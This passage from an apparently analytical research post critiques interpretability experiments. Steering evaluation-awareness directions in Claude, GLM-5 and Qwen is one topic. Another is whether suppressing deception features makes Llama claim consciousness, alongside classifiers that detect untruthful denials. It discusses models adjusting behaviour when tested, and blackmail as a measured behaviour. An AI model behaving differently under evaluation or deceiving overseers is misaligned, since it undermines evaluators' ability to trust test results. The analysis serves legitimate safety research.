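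The discussion of the post also suggests how an evaluation direction could affect alignment without changing awareness. One commenter guessed that Qwen had learned to associate the word "human" with honest and cooperative behaviour, so steering away from human graders would also steer away from that behaviour. The commenter who reran the experiment had one direction for who grades and another for what they grade, and removed the component the two shared to see what each contributed separately. It would be useful to run the same check on Anthropic's evaluation directions, removing what they share with directions for fiction, danger and human oversight.

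According to Smith, the AISI team still thought that Anthropic's experiments had probably detected models adjusting their behaviour to tests, but wanted more evidence. That seems right, since the replication used a different model and its failed control doesn't refute the result in Claude. But the failed control does mean that a change in Claude's behaviour under steering isn't enough to show that awareness caused it. Early results also suggested that changing GLM-5's representation of the test's purpose, for example from measuring safety to measuring capability, worked at least as well as suppressing awareness.

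In the table, "open" means that none of the results above settles the question.

| Test | Result | What it allows an evaluator to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The model mentions tests less often | Passed in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The edit affects what the model says about tests |
| A model with known awareness acts as though deployed | Passed in the model trained to use type hints | Steering can turn off a habit that depends on evaluation |
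| Random direction | Passed in an informal rerun on Qwen | In that model, one arbitrary disturbance wasn't enough to change the behaviour |
| Direction from an unrelated pair of sentences | Failed in GLM-5, according to the news article | A change in blackmail there can't be attributed to awareness |
| Mathematics and tool use | Monitored in GLM-5 | At most, that steering did no severe general damage |
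| New probes for awareness, trained after the edit | Open | If they fail, good behaviour after the edit is more reassuring |
| Directions from several wordings | Open | If they agree, one choice of wording doesn't explain the result |
| Steering compared with a prompt that reduces awareness | Open | If behaviour changes in the same way, a side effect of steering is less likely |

### Deception features and claims of consciousness

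Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, began with a prompt and did not edit the model. The prompt tells the model to focus on its own focus, stay with the present state and avoid abstract, third-person explanations. After this prompt, GPT-4.1 reported some kind of subjective experience in all 50 trials. It never did so when it first wrote about Roman history or generated ideas about consciousness, or when it was asked about its experience straight away.

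To find out whether the model's reports of being conscious were role-play, Berg and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B with SAE features whose labels mentioned deception or role-play. In each trial, they gave the model the same prompt, let it respond, and asked whether it was conscious in that moment. They first varied one feature at a time. For six representative features, subtracting the feature's direction made the model say yes in nearly every trial, while adding it made the model say yes much less often.

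They then picked two to four features at random for each trial and steered with them together. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials under suppression and 16% of 50 under amplification, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Berg and colleagues argue that if the model claimed consciousness to play a part, amplifying features for role-play and deception should have produced more of these claims rather than fewer. Taken at face value, they say, the result suggests that the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious. They don't claim that it shows the model is conscious.

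The argument assumes that the features do what their labels suggest, and some of the results count against this. One feature's label describes instructions to stay in a role-play by hiding that one is artificial. Amplifying that feature should make the model hide that it is a machine, but the model insisted that it was one.

The model's answers suggest another explanation, which is that amplifying these features may have made it write about pretence rather than deceive anyone. With the features amplified, it described itself as "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and called its words "a fabrication of awareness". A text about a machine faking awareness will naturally include a denial that the machine is conscious, whether or not the denial is true.

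The edit also used negative steering, not erasure, so it may have put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces, rather than the state of a model that has simply stopped deceiving.

### The checks on truthfulness and other prompts

To test whether the features affected honesty more generally, Berg and colleagues ran the same edits on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions. A language model judged 44% of answers truthful under suppression and 20% under amplification. Suppression did better in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

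This is good evidence that the features affect more than talk about consciousness. But the comparison is between suppression and amplification, and leaves out the unedited model. Suppression may have made the model more truthful, amplification may have made it less truthful, or both edits may have done damage, with amplification doing more. The judge still counted 56% of the answers under suppression as untruthful, so suppression did not make the model reliably truthful on these questions.

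TruthfulQA also doesn't measure lying directly. A model can repeat a popular myth because its training text contained the myth, without representing it as false. A better check would use lies the researcher knows about. For example, the researcher could tell the model a password, instruct it to deny knowing one, and then suppress the features. If the model stops denying it, the features help sustain that lie. As with a model trained to have evaluation awareness, the researcher would know beforehand that the behavior is present.

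The next check repeated the edits after the three control prompts, with 20 trials each. The model never claimed experience under either suppression or amplification. This rules out the simplest agreeableness explanation, that suppression makes the model say yes to any question. With 20 trials, though, the true rate of experience claims after each prompt could be as high as about 14%.

Berg and colleagues treat the control prompts as evidence that the effect is specific to self-reference. But the same result counts against their suggestion that the model's usual denials are role-play. If they were, suppressing role-play and deception should have weakened those denials too, and it didn't. The suggestion could hold only in a narrower form, in which the usual denials are honest and only the denials after the self-referential prompt are not.

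A third check covered subjects that developers train models to avoid, such as violence and self-harm. Berg and colleagues wanted to know whether suppression merely weakened the effects of safety training, which could also weaken a trained denial of consciousness. Most scores stayed close to 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, which makes differences in either direction hard to see. The average for toxic content was 1.00 under suppression and 2.05 under amplification, so the features affected at least one of these subjects, but in the opposite direction from what weakened safety training would predict.

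### Agreeableness and style

Suppression might still make the model more likely to go along with the current conversation. The self-referential prompt contains an instruction to stay in the present and avoid third-person explanations. A claim of experience follows that instruction, while a typical denial, such as an explanation that language models process text without experience, breaks it. One answer under suppression, "Focus on the present state. Yes.", repeats the prompt almost word for word.

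A change in style could produce the same pattern. Berg and colleagues describe the claims under suppression as brief and immediate, and the denials under amplification as longer and more mechanical. In Ong and colleagues' tests, the largest shared side effect of steering was a change in how elaborate or terse the answers were. If suppression makes the model prefer short first-person sentences, it becomes more likely to answer "Yes. I am." than to write a paragraph about algorithms, even if its honesty hasn't changed.

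Two simple controls would help. The first is to steer with unrelated features at the same strength, such as features for cookery or formal writing, which Berg and colleagues don't report doing. If some of these also produce claims of consciousness, the effect isn't specific to deception. The second is to ask both "Are you conscious?" and "Is it true that you are not conscious?", because a model that simply agrees will say yes to both.

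### Classifiers that look for untruthful denials

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, did ask the question in both directions, though without steering. They tested Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. They asked about 50 general questions on whether something, such as having subjective experiences, was true of humans, language models or the model itself. Other questions covered the senses and emotions.

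Kaiser and Enderby then trained linear classifiers on the models' activations to detect whether the correct answer to a question was yes or no. Such a classifier may instead learn to predict what the model is about to say, so they included training questions with an instruction to answer yes, or to answer no, whatever the truth. They also added questions about knowledge that models probably have but learn to deny, including how to assemble a firearm.

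The larger models generally denied being conscious, and the most accurate classifier gave similar results. For Qwen3-32B, the average probability of answering yes to the general questions was 0.97 for humans and 0.12 for the model itself. The classifier's values were 0.98 and 0.07. When Kaiser and Enderby forced Qwen to answer yes, the classifier still gave low values for the model's own consciousness. The values from two other classifiers mostly changed to match the forced answers, so the researchers trusted those classifiers less.

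The classifier must also detect untruthful denials. Kaiser and Enderby tested it on denials of knowledge about fraud, cybersecurity and manipulation, which were not in the training data. It gave probabilities close to one that the model had this knowledge, contradicting the model's answers. But the example questions in both the training and test sets begin by asking whether it is true that the model has knowledge about something. In training, the correct answer to the positive version was always yes. The classifier may partly have learned that questions worded like this have the answer yes, which would not help it judge denials of consciousness.

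The disagreement with Berg and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. Their Llama model also denied being conscious after ordinary prompts. Kaiser and Enderby tried a similar self-referential prompt, and it did raise the probability of a yes. The results for Llama 3.1 70B, which is close to the model that Berg and colleagues steered, were:

| General questions | Model's yes, ordinary prompt | Model's yes, self-referential prompt | Classifier's yes, ordinary prompt | Classifier's yes, self-referential prompt |
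|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is conscious | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| The model is not conscious | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Humans are conscious | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Humans are not conscious | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

After the self-referential prompt, the model was about as likely to answer yes when asked if it was conscious as when asked if it was not conscious. Its confidence that humans are conscious also fell sharply. This looks more like confusion than a newly revealed belief. Kaiser and Enderby likewise found that most of the increase came from a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states, and that the models' written reasoning after the prompt was often incoherent.

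The classifier also became unreliable after the self-referential prompt. Its values for a statement and its negation should add up to about 1, but they added up to 0.29 for the model and 0.54 for humans. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the denials under ordinary prompts are sincere, but the classifier can't settle whether they are sincere in the condition that Berg and colleagues studied.

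A sincere denial doesn't show that a model has no experience, either. Developers often train models to deny consciousness, and that training alone could lead a model to represent the denial as true. Kaiser and Enderby similarly point out that a model can be truthful without having accurate knowledge of itself.

They suggest that suppressing deception features may change what the model represents as true instead of stopping it from lying, and propose using steering and classifiers together. The rival readings then make different predictions:

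- If suppression stops a lie, the classifier should indicate that the model represents itself as conscious before the edit as well as after it. Only the spoken answer should change.
- If suppression changes what the model represents as true, the classifier's reading and the answer should change together.
- If suppression makes the model more agreeable, it should say yes to both versions of the question, with little change in the classifier's reading.

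This experiment needs a correction because adding the steering vector αv at a layer changes a linear classifier's score there by α(w·v) on every question, where w is the classifier's weight vector. Asking questions with known answers under the same steering would show how much of the change is unrelated to consciousness.

| Test of the deception features | Result | What it allows a reader to conclude |
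|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness under suppression and amplification | Passed, 96% against 16% | The features affect the answer to this question after this prompt |
| Truthfulness on other subjects | Partly passed, 44% against 20%, without the unedited model | The features also affect how often the model gives false answers |
| Other prompts | No claims under either edit | Suppression doesn't make the model say yes to everything, and the usual denials aren't shown to be role-play |
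| Subjects that safety training discourages | Inconclusive, because most scores were near the minimum | Little about whether the edit weakens safety training |
| Unrelated features of equal strength | Not reported | If they have no effect, steering at this strength isn't enough to explain the claims |
| The question in its negative form, under steering | Not reported | If the answers are consistent, agreeableness is a poor explanation |
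| Known lies | Not reported | If suppression stops them, the features help to sustain deception |
| Classifier readings during steering | Not run | Whether the edit changes only the answer or also what the model represents as true |
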